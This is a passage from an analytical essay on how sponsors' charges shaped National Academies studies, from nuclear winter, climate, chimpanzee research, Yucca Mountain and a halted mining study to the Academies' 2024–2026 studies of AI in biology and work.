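The committee also missed nuclear winter, which later became the most discussed global effect of nuclear war. *Nuclear winter* (Martin, 1988) traces the committee's work to a debate over whether supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986) also describes ozone as the major issue at the time. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks modeled a war fought with the smaller warheads that were replacing the multi-megaton bombs of the 1950s. They found no significant loss of ozone, because smaller explosions lift less nitrogen oxide into the upper atmosphere.

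Crutzen and Birks then thought of the smoke from burning cities and forests, which could block enough sunlight to make noon look like twilight. Other scientists calculated that the smoke would cause severe cooling, which became known as nuclear winter. The charge does not explain why the 1975 report missed this effect, since even a committee told to look at every consequence can examine only those that somebody has thought of.

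Nuclear winter research also shows that a war's total yield is a poor guide to cooling unless the targets are known. One early paper included a scenario in which a 100-megaton war, fought with 1,000 bombs, burned a vast number of cities and caused severe cooling. Many readers concluded that any war of that size would do the same, but Martin argues that a militarily realistic attack with the same yield would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling. The theory's supporters and critics also disagreed about what they had to prove. Supporters wanted to show that the worst case could happen, while critics wanted the most likely outcome. A sponsor can settle that disagreement in advance by specifying one or the other in the charge.

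The Defense Department asked the Academies about the new theory in early 1983. The resulting National Research Council study, *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), dealt only with the atmosphere.

### A climate study inside an energy law

In July 1979 President Carter proposed spending $88 billion to make liquid fuel from coal and shale. Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist, warned that such fuels would release more carbon dioxide than the fossil fuels already in use. He wrote to Handler that he hoped the nation would try to understand the long-term consequences before it committed the money. Congress instead did both at once in the Energy Security Act of June 1980, which created a corporation to promote synthetic fuels and ordered the Academy to study carbon dioxide. The study was ordered partly to satisfy worried senators, according to *Early Climate Change Consensus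 at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010).

The Act called for "a comprehensive study" of how burning fossil fuels, including the new synthetic ones, would affect atmospheric carbon dioxide. The study was also to assess the "economic, physical, climatic and social effects". This charge covered the effects of the fuels but not whether the country should produce them. Congress allowed three years for the work, but very little was done for almost a year because the White House science office had provided only $250,000. The rest of the money was approved in June 1981. In 2025, the Academies avoided this problem by using their own money for a study of greenhouse gases.

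William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the committee, which published its report, *Changing Climate*, in October 1983. The members took warming seriously, and Nierenberg wrote in the preface that the problem was too important to ignore "until the fog lifts". But the committee called for more research and did not recommend immediate changes to US energy policy.

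Several findings made waiting look reasonable. The average projection had carbon dioxide reaching about twice its earlier level around 2070, whereas the usual method, which assumed that fossil fuel use would grow by 4.3% a year, put the doubling at 2035. The committee estimated that a doubling would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C and thought the lower end more probable. The charge was broad enough for the committee to consider unlikely disasters too, and the abstract of the National Research Council's *Changing climate* mentions impacts with "a low probability but a high cost". One was the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would raise sea levels. Experts at a 1982 workshop thought it highly unlikely that the ice sheet could disappear in less than 200 years.

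### The chair, the charge and the members

Twenty-five years later three historians, Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell, blamed the chair, Nierenberg, for the report's calm tone. In *From chicken little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), they described an emerging consensus among climate scientists that the world would warm by 2 to 3°C, probably by the middle of the 21st century. The scientists expected serious harm, including a sea level rise of at least 70 centimeters. The historians argued that Nierenberg had rewritten the summary and conclusions to play down the physical scientists' concerns and emphasize the views of two economists.

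The 2010 paper is a reply to the historians. Its lead author, Nicolas Nierenberg, is the chair's son, so its judgments need checking against documents, and it cites many from the Scripps archives. Some of its points are strong. The historians had suggested that the chair's conservative politics and work for Ronald Reagan helped him get the job, but his colleagues had put him in charge of the preparatory panel a year before Reagan's election. They had quoted a memo in which he said the effect of carbon dioxide was "not particularly different" from other problems, but the memo was about the difficulty of forecasting climate. They had also said that he added, without evidence, the statement that lower warming was more probable, but it came from a subcommittee on detecting climate change.

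The reply also explains why the committee included economists. In October 1979 Senator Abraham Ribicoff sent Handler draft language requiring a study of economic and social effects. The Academy then asked Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, to lead a preliminary panel on those effects, and several of its members later joined Nierenberg's committee. Schelling was the sole author of the chapter on society. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, produced the emissions projections behind the later doubling date. The charge therefore helped bring in two people whose chapters made delay easier to defend.

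However, groups working on other questions had also stopped short of urging major action, as the documents collected by Nierenberg and colleagues show.

| Group | Question | Position on action |
|---|---|---|
| JASON, a panel of physicists who advised the government, 1979 | Chosen by the group, with no sponsor | Too early for "far-reaching actions" |
| Panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, 1979 | How well can scientists estimate the effect on climate? | None. Social effects lay outside its expertise |
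| Schelling's panel, spring 1980 | What are the economic and social effects? | "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop" |
| *Changing Climate*, 1983 | How will carbon dioxide levels change, and with what effects? | More research, and no immediate change in energy policy |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 1983 | Can we delay a greenhouse warming? | More alarming projections, but no short-term change in energy policy possible |

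The five tests are not independent, because William Nierenberg helped write the JASON report and sat on Schelling's panel. Schelling's panel had reached its conclusion before the Act passed, so the idea of waiting probably did not come from the final charge. The Environmental Protection Agency's report is a useful comparison because the agency was more alarmed by the science and still proposed no quick change in policy.

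The members also imposed a limit that does not appear in the quoted part of the Act. In March 1982 the atmospheric scientist Leonard Machta worried that Schelling's chapter would raise more questions in Congress than it settled. According to the minutes, he was reassured to hear that "no recommendations were to be made" on policy. The group agreed that talk of mitigation (action to limit the warming) was "premature". Most of the outside reviewers thought the draft balanced, but two objected. One wanted it to do more to counter extreme predictions. The other, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained that it gave an impression of "let's cool it" and wanted the committee to promote nuclear power.

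The reply does not fully clear the chair. Its authors could not find the draft that went to the reviewers or the committee's response to their comments, so nobody can trace who made the last changes to the summary. The minutes show little conflict, but that is weak evidence that everybody was happy with the wording. The two papers also partly address different questions. The historians could be right that there was a consensus on how much warming to expect, and the reply could be right that there was none on policy.

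The chair probably influenced the emphasis, as any chair would, but there is little evidence that he overrode his colleagues. The charge brought economists into the study and left the members to decide how to treat uncertainty, which they treated mainly as a reason to wait. If Congress had asked how much damage 20 years of delay would do if the higher estimates of warming proved right, the same members would have had to estimate that damage, though they might still have advised research first.

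### Asking about methods instead of likelihood

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, thought the greatest gap in the study of nuclear war was its probability. He proposed that several prestigious scientific bodies estimate how often nuclear deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate, could be expected to fail. In a paper for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a committee member credits this proposal with leading to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023).

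In a 2019 law, Congress told the Defense Department to hire the Academies to examine the government's methods for assessing the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and how those assessments affect strategy. According to the National Academies, the committee's first two tasks were to identify the risks and explore earlier research on assessing them. It saw its main job as deciding whether analytical methods could be applied to the risks at all. The committee could fulfill this charge without estimating the chance of a war.

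A credible estimate would have been valuable because small yearly risks add up, as they did in the first Kansas assessment. If deterrence had a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure over 75 years would be about 53%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 7%. These rates are invented, but they show that when experts disagree tenfold about a small yearly risk, they can also disagree about whether nuclear war is more likely than not in the lifetime of a child born today.

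Still, Congress had a defensible reason to ask first about methods for estimating the risk. There is no series of past nuclear wars from which to calculate a rate, and an estimate published by the Academies might have seemed more reliable than it was. A charge about superintelligence could likewise ask how experts might estimate the risk of disaster instead of how large they think it is.

The second phase dealt with the assumptions and methods behind US security strategy. The National Academies planned a classified report with an unclassified summary, and later published an abbreviated version of a restricted report. The public could therefore read less about how officials use risk estimates than about how analysts might make them.

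### The effects of a war, without its probability

In the defense act for fiscal year 2021, Congress asked the National Academies to review the environmental, social and economic effects that could unfold in the "weeks-to-decades" after nuclear wars, from small regional exchanges to large ones between major powers. This range improved on the single yield assumed in 1975 because it let readers see how the effects depend on the scenario. But the charge took war as given, so this committee was not asked how likely war was either.

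The 2025 committee worked with four scenarios it considered plausible, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Real Impact of a Nuclear Bomb*. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) leaves out radioactive fallout and does not focus on people killed directly by the explosions. The 1975 committee had studied radiation but did not know about nuclear winter, which the 2025 committee revisited. Neither report gives a total for the harm a nuclear war would do.

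The 2025 committee found major uncertainties at every step from the use of nuclear weapons to the harm to people. It recommended that federal agencies support projects in which research groups compare their models. Daniel (2025) wrote in *Multi-Agency Cooperation Needed to Accurately Model Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that existing models were incomplete and out of date.

At the launch, which the Academies held with the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads, speakers also urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes (Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war*). That makes sense if past studies mostly modeled the worst wars. But a government deciding how much to spend to prevent a catastrophe also needs to know how bad the extreme cases could be and how likely they are. Congress had not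 asked either committee to estimate that likelihood.

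## Can a committee or the Academies get past the sponsor's question?

The two recent nuclear war committees kept to what Congress had asked and did not estimate the likelihood of a war. Other committees have gone further than their sponsors asked, and in 2025 the Academies chose a question and paid for the study themselves. But a sponsor can stop paying before a committee has answered anything.

### Are chimpanzees necessary?

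In 2010 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned to move 176 chimpanzees from Alamogordo, New Mexico, to a research center in Texas. Scientists did no invasive research on the animals at Alamogordo but could resume it in Texas. NIH expected the move to save $2 million a year. Animal rights activists, primate experts and New Mexico's governor objected, and three US senators asked the Academies to study whether medical research still needed chimpanzees. NIH suspended the move and paid for the study.

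The charge printed in the Institute of Medicine's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011) asked whether chimpanzees "are or will be necessary" for biomedical discoveries and for testing treatments, and whether disease-related behavioral research needed them. It also invited recommendations on "scientific parameters" for their use. It did not mention ethics, although people had objected to the move partly because of the ethics of such research.

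The omission affected who joined the committee. Most of its scientists had expertise in infectious disease, and Jeffrey Kahn, the chair, was the only one of the 12 members with advanced training in ethics. In *Lessons learned*, Kahn (2014) wrote that both the membership and the charge limited what the committee could do about ethics.

The members took up ethics anyway, writing that any judgment of necessity raises ethical issues and that the research had to be valuable enough to offset its "moral costs". This is a fair reading of the word "necessary". An experiment can be the only way to learn something that isn't worth an animal's suffering, so a committee needs some view of what is worth it before calling the experiment necessary. The members also argued that using chimpanzees requires a stronger justification because of their closeness to humans, which is also what makes them useful in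 research.

The committee built these ideas into its recommendations. It said NIH should allow biomedical research on chimpanzees only if no other model was suitable, if researchers could not ethically do the study on people, and if going without chimpanzees would significantly slow or prevent important progress against serious disease. Kahn pointed out in The Hastings Center's *Raising the Bar* that the second condition reverses the traditional presumption about research animals, since scientists would have to rule out human subjects before using chimpanzees.

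Behavioral studies had to offer otherwise unattainable insights, cause as little pain as possible and use only "acquiescent" animals. Kahn explained that these animals showed they were willing to submit to a procedure, so the committee did not have to claim that a chimpanzee can consent. In both kinds of research, the animals had to live in surroundings suited to their natural behavior. Kahn defended the housing rule partly on the scientific ground that animals under less stress yield better data. That kind of argument helps a committee justify an ethical rule when its charge is scientific.

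The committee concluded in December 2011 that most current biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. It made a possible exception for a few monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made proteins used as drugs) already in development. It split evenly over whether developing a vaccine to prevent hepatitis C required chimpanzees. The dispute was about challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate subjects and then deliberately infect them, which they cannot ethically do to people. Some members thought researchers needed such a trial in chimpanzees to pick a promising vaccine. The others thought it could be important but was not necessary, since HIV vaccines had gone into human trials without one. The members had agreed on the criteria, but the criteria did not specify how much delay was too much.

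Kahn's essay for The Hastings Center also explains why the committee did not recommend a complete ban. The committee had to decide whether chimpanzees *will be* necessary, and nobody could rule out a future epidemic that would require them. This explanation is only partly convincing, because a committee could judge that possibility too remote to matter. More importantly, the charge kept the committee from considering whether an experiment could be necessary for medicine and still be wrong. If the committee had been asked whether research on chimpanzees was *acceptable*, it could have recommended a ban on the grounds that such research was wrong even when necessary.

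Critics on both sides of the animal research debate noticed the problem. In *Afterthoughts on IoM report on the use of chimps in scientific research* (2011), Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, called the charge "clearly ill-posed" because it tried to separate science from ethics. Other critics said the report paid too little attention to ethics.

NIH's director accepted the recommendations on the day the report came out and stopped new awards until NIH had a process for applying them (Collins (2011), *Statement by NIH Director Dr. Francis Collins*). In June 2013 NIH decided to send all but about 50 of its chimpanzees to sanctuaries, according to Scientific American's *NIH Will Curb Research on Chimps*. It gave up the rest in November 2015. By then it had approved no new biomedical projects under the criteria, and a new endangered species listing required researchers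 to get a permit for any work that might harm a captive chimpanzee (NIH (2015)). NIH therefore ended up close to the ban the committee had felt unable to recommend.

This was an easy case for a committee to win, partly because NIH had little to lose by giving up chimpanzees. Only 53 of its more than 94,000 active projects used them in 2011. It had stopped breeding them in 1995, and its colony was on course to largely die out by 2037. The committee's reading of its charge also had to pass report review, and its 13 reviewers included the primatologists Jane Goodall and Frans de Waal. A committee that added ethics to a charge about one of an agency's main programs would probably meet more resistance from reviewers and the sponsor.

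### A million years instead of 10,000

NIH was free to reject the chimpanzee report, but EPA had less freedom with a 1995 report on nuclear waste because of a phrase in the law that required the report.

In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, the only site the government could study for burying high-level nuclear waste. In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress told EPA to set a radiation standard for the site after getting advice from the National Academy of Sciences on three questions. A National Research Council committee answered them in *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995).

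| Question from Congress | Committee's answer |
|---|---|
| Would a limit on the radiation dose to individuals reasonably protect the public? | A limit on each person's *risk* would, if people accept that very low doses carry a negligible risk |
| Could oversight after the site closes keep people from breaching it? | There is no scientific basis for assuming so |
| Can scientists predict the chance that people will breach it over 10,000 years? | No |

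The committee preferred a limit on risk because scientists often revise their estimates of how much harm a given dose does. A risk limit would stay the same after such a revision, while a dose limit might need a new regulation.

The committee's most important recommendation was to test the site against the standard at the time of greatest risk, within the period when the geology would remain stable, which it estimated at about a million years. This did not directly answer any of the three questions. EPA's general standard for nuclear waste applied for 10,000 years, but the committee found "no scientific basis" for that limit. Calculations it received suggested that the risk might peak tens to hundreds of thousands of years after burial, or even later.

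Ten thousand years is short compared with how long some of this waste stays radioactive. Neptunium-237, one of the materials meant for Yucca Mountain, has a half-life of over two million years. If the half-life is rounded to two million years, more than 99% would remain after 10,000 years and about 71% after a million. The danger to people nearby can also grow over time, because the metal containers may keep the waste away from groundwater for thousands of years before they fail.

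The committee did not have to stretch its charge far. Besides asking the three questions, Congress had requested "findings and recommendations on reasonable standards" to protect public health, and a standard has to apply for some length of time. The committee left it to policy makers to decide what level of risk was acceptable, whether the country should go ahead with a repository, and whether Yucca Mountain could meet the standard. It also conceded that the choice of time period had policy aspects it had not addressed.

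EPA's 2001 rule kept the 10,000-year period and limited the dose to a person living near the site to 15 millirem a year during it. The Energy Department also had to calculate the later peak dose, but no limit applied to it. EPA argued that computer models were too unreliable over longer periods, and that its other programs and many foreign ones used 10,000 years. The Energy Department had called a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable".

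These were serious objections. The committee itself had said that nobody could forecast how people would live in the distant future, and recommended assuming they would live much as people do now. But it thought scientists could put bounds on the geology, including earthquakes, volcanoes and changes in climate, for about a million years.

Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for them on this point in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), because the 1992 Act required EPA's standard to be "based upon and consistent with the findings and recommendations" of the Academy. The judges agreed that these words left EPA some flexibility. But EPA had adopted a period that the Academy had expressly rejected, and the judges thought this would be lawful only if "based upon" meant "in disregard of".

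The court rejected EPA's other arguments. EPA pointed out that Congress had mentioned 10,000 years in its third question, but the judges replied that the same law told EPA exactly how to set the period. They thought the committee's remark about policy aspects was too slight to outweigh its clear recommendation. They also saw little value in requiring a calculation without a limit.

The ruling made the report binding only in part. The judges wrote that if EPA had started from the peak and then adjusted for policy concerns, "this might be a very different case". EPA could write a new standard consistent with the report or ask Congress to change the law. In 2009, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear waste sites, finished extending its rules for Yucca Mountain to cover up to a million years.

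Congress may not have meant to give the Academy this much power. The negotiators who settled the law's final text wrote that they wanted expert guidance, not specific standards, and that EPA would still make the decision. Even so, the law's wording mattered more than that of the three questions. The Yucca Mountain committee, unlike the alcohol committee, was free to make recommendations, and the law gave those recommendations force.

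### Stopping the money in Appalachia

A law like the 1992 Act helps only if the committee finishes its study. In 2015, after pressure from campaigners, West Virginia's environmental regulator asked for a review of how mountaintop removal affects the health of people nearby. Mountaintop removal is surface mining in which companies blast away the tops of mountains to reach the coal. In August 2016, the Interior Department's mining office announced a two-year, $1 million study by the Academies, according to Coal River Mountain Watch (2017), a local group opposed to the practice.

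On 18 August 2017, about halfway through the study, the office told the Academies to stop all work. The office wrote that the department was reviewing grants and agreements worth more than $100,000, "largely as a result of the department's changing budget situation" (Environmental Protection, *DOI Orders Study of Mountaintop Removal's Health Effects Halted*, 2017). The Academies went ahead with the meetings they had scheduled for the next week in Kentucky. Then they waited for the department to finish its review, as Inside Climate News' *Trump Admin. Halts Mountaintop Mining Health Risks Study by National Academies* reported.

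Opponents did not believe the budget explanation. Raúl Grijalva, a Democratic congressman, called the halt a favor to the mining industry. He and several colleagues disputed the budget explanation in a letter to the interior secretary, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Grijalva, Pallone Urge Interior to Resume NAS Study on Mountaintop Removal Mining* (2017). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Department of Interior Halts Study on Health Risks of Coal* (2017) noted that this seemed to be the only study halted, although the review was supposed to cover all the department's large grants. If so, that is good evidence that the study's subject influenced the decision, but not proof, because the group is an advocacy organization and was describing the first days of the review.

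Stopping payment is more powerful than editing a report. To change a finding, an official has to see it first, and the Academies do not show drafts to sponsors, but an official can stop the money without knowing what the committee would have found. If findings are edited, committee members can write a dissent or refuse to sign, whereas after a halt they may have no findings to defend. The agency can also give a budgetary reason for the halt, so nobody there has to argue with the scientists.

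Federal law offers little protection against interference. The penalty under Section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act is that the agency is barred from using the advice, which does not deter an agency that doesn't want it.

Halting a study has drawbacks for the sponsor too. The research under review remains public, and committee members can still write about it as individuals, though without the Academies' authority. A halt also attracts attention. Rosenberg (2017), who had been an adviser, a federal manager and a member of an Academies board, reported in *Halting a National Academy of Sciences Study Is Unacceptable* never having seen the government stop a study in progress before. The prospect of such attention probably deters sponsors less now that agencies have cancelled dozens of the Academies' contracts.

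The Academies could protect studies better by securing the money in advance, as they tried to do for the uranium study. When the Interior Department stopped paying for the Appalachian study, no other funder had committed to take over.

### A study that no agency requested

In 2025 the Academies began a study whose question no sponsor could word or veto. In late July EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 endangerment finding, which determined that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and is the legal basis for federal climate rules. On 7 August the Academies announced a fast study of whether greenhouse gas emissions "are reasonably anticipated to endanger public health and welfare" in the United States, focusing on evidence published since 2009 (Lowry 2025, *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence*). The question closely follows the wording of the Clean Air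 Act, so the answer would bear directly on EPA's decision.

Inside Climate News' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science* described the self-funded study as a departure from the Academies' usual practice of answering requests. Two of the Academies' endowments paid for it, according to AIP, a federation of physical science societies. Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University, led the committee (Guillén, 2025, *National Academies launches ‘fast-track’ climate review ahead of EPA rulemaking*).

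The committee published its 137-page report, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (National Academies, 2025), on 17 September, 41 days after the announcement and five days before EPA stopped taking public comments. A commissioned study would almost certainly have missed the deadline, since a federal contract alone can take months to arrange.

The committee found the evidence of harm to human health "beyond scientific dispute", as Bloomberg Government's *US Science Panel Says Greenhouse Gas Dangers 'Beyond Dispute'* (2025) reported. It also judged EPA's 2009 finding to be accurate and "now reinforced by even stronger evidence", according to a passage quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *National Academies of Science Report* (2025). This verdict is much plainer than those on uranium or the Kansas laboratory. The evidence was stronger,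 but the committee had also been asked directly whether there was a danger.

### The dispute with Congress

Republicans in Congress began investigating before the report came out. James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, demanded documents from Marcia McNutt, the president of the National Academy of Sciences (E&E News' *Republicans probe National Academies’ ‘partisan’ climate review*). Comer called the decision to do the study "a blatant partisan act to undermine the Trump Administration" and objected to the use of private donors' money and to possible bias among the study committee's members.

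Comer also complained that no government agency seemed to have requested the study (House Oversight Committee, *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA*). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, made the same point.

The Academies defended the study when they released it. Speakers noted that the Clean Air Act directs EPA to consider the Academies' input. They said that the endowment money was meant "to ensure the independence of the project" and that the Academies had moved quickly to meet EPA's deadline, AIP reported. The speakers addressed the complaints about money and timing but not the one about the members. An atmospheric scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists defended the Academies on that point, calling them "very transparent" about how they choose and vet authors (E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment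 finding, risking feud with Trump*).

The complaint that nobody asked for the report is weak. The Academies had paid for their own reports before, including one on terrorism in 2002, and the Institute of Medicine used to state in its reports that it identified medical issues "upon its own initiative". The report was plainly timed to influence one decision by one administration, but it would have been of little use after that decision.

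A better objection is that the National Academies now promise not to undertake work that appears to "have a foregone conclusion", and few climate scientists can have expected this committee to find that greenhouse gases were harmless. Strong evidence makes an answer predictable without making the study biased, but the Academies had also written the question, paid for the work, chosen the members and run the review. A self-initiated study frees a committee from a sponsor's preferences, but it also removes an outside party that might have asked for different wording.

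The report also had less legal force than the one on Yucca Mountain. An agency that only has to *consider* a report can read it, disagree and give its reasons. EPA did roughly that with the Yucca Mountain report in 2001, but it lost in court because the law required more than consideration.

The dispute over climate work then spread to the Academies' other funding. In 2026 Republican lawmakers, alleging conflicts of interest on some climate panels, joined President Trump in proposing to end all federal money for the Academies. By August the Academies had hired a lobbying firm led by Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, according to Zhang.

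### Could the Academies do it again?

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to another fast study. The National Academy of Sciences ended 2025 with a surplus of $3.6 million, enough to pay for two studies the size of the one on uranium. The surplus came after it raised almost four times as much from members' dues as in 2024, attracted more donations and froze hiring.

Staff are harder to replace. Federal contracts pay for many of the people who organize committees, and the Research Council had lost about a sixth of its workforce. Randy Schekman, who chairs a current consensus study, told Zhang that staff shortages had affected even work funded mostly by private donors. The Research Council spent 27% less money from the National Science Foundation in 2025 than in 2024 and 20% less from NASA, but 10% more from the Department of Energy. A spokesperson said that a year's spending partly reflects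 awards made earlier, so these figures are a poor measure of how many contracts the Academies lost.

The Academies are also losing some of the boards that help frame new studies. Their 2025 reorganization merged five divisions into two centers and could eliminate up to a fifth of their advisory boards (Mervis (2025), in *U.S. National Academies adopts new business model to weather a financial storm*). The Academies had already run deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023, so the federal cuts are not the only cause of their troubles (Wadman (2025), in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*).

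The larger deterrent is the possible loss of federal money, which still pays for most of the Academies' work. A self-funded report costing a million dollars or so could put a far larger sum at risk. It is hard to say how much of the Academies' political trouble the greenhouse gas study caused, because they lost contracts in 2025 as part of wider cuts to science, and Republicans also objected to other climate panels. Schekman thought that the Academies' leaders had tried to keep a low profile, and that this "did nothing to limit the attacks". If that is right, caution will not protect the Academies, but leaders who fear losing the remaining contracts may still be cautious.

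### What each route needs

A committee that wants to go beyond its charge needs wording in the charge that it can interpret broadly. The chimpanzee committee had "necessary" and the Yucca Mountain committee had "reasonable standards", but Virginia's charge left no such room because it explicitly ruled out advice on whether to permit mining. The committee also needs members willing to take up the wider question and reviewers who accept its reading of the charge. The sponsor can still ignore the result, so this approach works best when the sponsor already nearly agrees.

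A statute can require an unwilling sponsor to follow a committee's report, but legislators have to write the law before they know what the committee will find. They can also change it later, as the judges reminded EPA. The statute can enforce only what the committee was allowed to recommend, so legislators need to give the committee's charge as much attention as the duty to follow the report.

Of the three, only independent money could have kept the Appalachian study going after August 2017. An endowment or a private donor would have had to cover at most the unspent part of its $1 million. To study a new question, the Academies also need staff who can start within days and enough other income to survive if the government objects.

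## What have the Academies been asked about AI?

By September 2026 the National Academies had studied how AI might affect biology, jobs and computer security, but apparently not whether people could keep control of an AI more capable than themselves. The best evidence is their own summary of their AI work, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026). It begins with public worry about the newest models and then names four projects: a 2024 meeting of experts on using AI responsibly in research, consensus studies of biology and of work, and a shorter publication on cybersecurity. None concerned loss of control or superintelligence.

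The article was a feature story, not a full catalog, and it was last updated on 24 September 2026, so it would not include any study that began later that autumn. Other AI projects had more practical aims. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* page announced workshops in spring 2026 on securing AI systems and on AI in cancer care. In an earlier report, the National Academies urged the Department of Energy to develop foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. In 2025 they presented a code of conduct for AI in medicine.

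The three main studies had different origins.

| | Biology (2025) | Work (2024) | Cybersecurity (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The president, by executive order | Congress, by statute | No outside requester named |
| Who paid | Mainly the Defense Department | National Science Foundation | A family's charitable fund |
| Recommendations | Required | Ruled out, although the statute required them | Ruled out |
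| Could people control superintelligence? | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

### Biology: tasks set by the president

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), gave the defense secretary 120 days to hire the Academies for a study of AI and biosecurity, meaning protection against the misuse of germs and toxins. The order set four tasks:

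- assess how AI can increase biosecurity risks, "including" risks from generative AI trained on biological data, and recommend ways to reduce them
- consider the national security implications of training generative AI on the government's biological data, and recommend ways to reduce those risks
- assess how AI can reduce biosecurity risks
- consider any further concerns and opportunities in AI and synthetic biology that the defense secretary thought appropriate

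The charge the National Academies posted repeats the first three tasks almost word for word. It omits the fourth, which would have let the Defense Department add questions of its own. It also narrows the committee's focus to transmissible threats that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, a limit that was not in the order.

The department helped set these limits. In the acknowledgments of the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the committee and staff thanked it for its "support and guidance in forming the scope for the study". Committees rarely acknowledge a sponsor's influence on their charge so openly, though it is unclear from the sentence which words the department wanted. In June 2024, officials from the department, the National Security Council and the White House science office also told the committee that they wanted a balanced account of benefits and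 risks.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the report came out. By then the study was under contract and the committee had held its public meetings, so the report did not depend on the order staying in force.

### What the biology committee found

The committee asked what AI tools add to what people could already do in biology. It considered three kinds of misuse, each harder than the last. Existing tools could design toxins, but the harm would probably stay local. The tools might predict a few features that make an existing germ more dangerous, but the data were too poor and the biology too complex for reliable predictions. No available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train such a tool.

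Someone would also have to make and test whatever the software designed. The committee thought AI did not necessarily make this physical work easier, although automated laboratories might later.

The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy instead of predicting when the dangers would grow. The Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, would watch for particular datasets and capabilities, and each one that appeared would trigger a specified check. For example, if an AI model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to copy itself, officials should assess the risk that somebody would use it to develop a weapon.

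Of the seven recommendations, only this one was about watching for dangerous capabilities. The others called for research on infectious agents, faster development of vaccines and treatments, and better biological data. That balance fits the charge, which covered benefits as well as risks. But the committee treated new datasets as the earliest sign of a dangerous capability while urging the government to pay for more of them. It did suggest weighing the benefits of such research against the potential for misuse.

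### The finding that dated fastest

The statement about new viruses was out of date within a few months. In September 2025, King and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. Brian Hie, the senior scientist on the project, had also written the Academies committee's background paper on AI models.

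The result does not show that AI can design a virus that infects people. The team used a small, well-studied virus as its template, so the committee's statement might still hold if "from scratch" means without any natural model. Physical work also remained a bottleneck, since the team had to build and test nearly 300 candidates. About one in 18 worked. Whether that counts as "predictably" is debatable, but the result came close enough to the committee's trigger to justify the check the committee had recommended.

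A report that has to describe current technology can therefore be accurate when the committee signs it and out of date within a year. The if-then recommendation stayed useful longer than the finding because it specified what officials should do when the finding stopped being true.

### Leaving out chatbots

The biology study's biggest gap was general-purpose AI. The committee excluded chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, except as possible future assistants for operating specialized tools, according to the introduction to its report. Yet the order covered AI in general and mentioned models trained on biological data only as an example. The numbered tasks in the charge kept that broad wording, but the introductory paragraph on the project page described a study of "AI-enabled biological design tools". No published record shows who chose the narrower reading. The alcohol study likewise excluded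 binge drinking, although its charge did not mention that exclusion.

A reasonable argument for the narrower scope is that a broader study might have duplicated work assigned to others. The same order required the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate whether people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In October 2024 a White House memorandum assigned the AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced general models for such dangers. But an amateur is more likely to ask a chatbot for help than to run protein design software, so the report covered only part of the question most readers would bring to it.

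The committee also used no classified information and wrote that the report was "not intended to be a threat assessment", so its verdict concerns what the tools can do, not how likely an attack is. The report includes a finding about toxins because the committee went slightly beyond the charge's focus on pandemics and examined smaller-scale threats.

### Work: recommendations required, then ruled out

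Congress ordered the study of AI and jobs in a defense act that became law on 1 January 2021. The act, excerpted in the National Academies' *Public Law 116-283*, gave the Academies two years to deliver a report with "findings and recommendations". A legal summary on LexBlog also said the report would include recommendations. But the charge printed in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) ends with "It will not provide recommendations." The National Academies list the National Science Foundation as the sponsor and do not explain the change. The requirement for recommendations was also dropped from the alcohol charge, so Congress cannot assume that a charge will include everything the statute requires.

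Despite the bar on recommendations, the Academies' public message still included advice. The news release *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments* (Blatt, 2024) called it "imperative" to track AI's progress and its effects on workers more closely. One of the committee's findings was that better measurement "is needed", which is effectively a recommendation. The bar probably made the advice less detailed, because the work committee, unlike the biology committee, could not tell particular agencies what to do.

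The report came out in November 2024, almost two years late. The delay probably made it more useful, because a report published on time would have come out about a month after ChatGPT's release and missed most of what followed.

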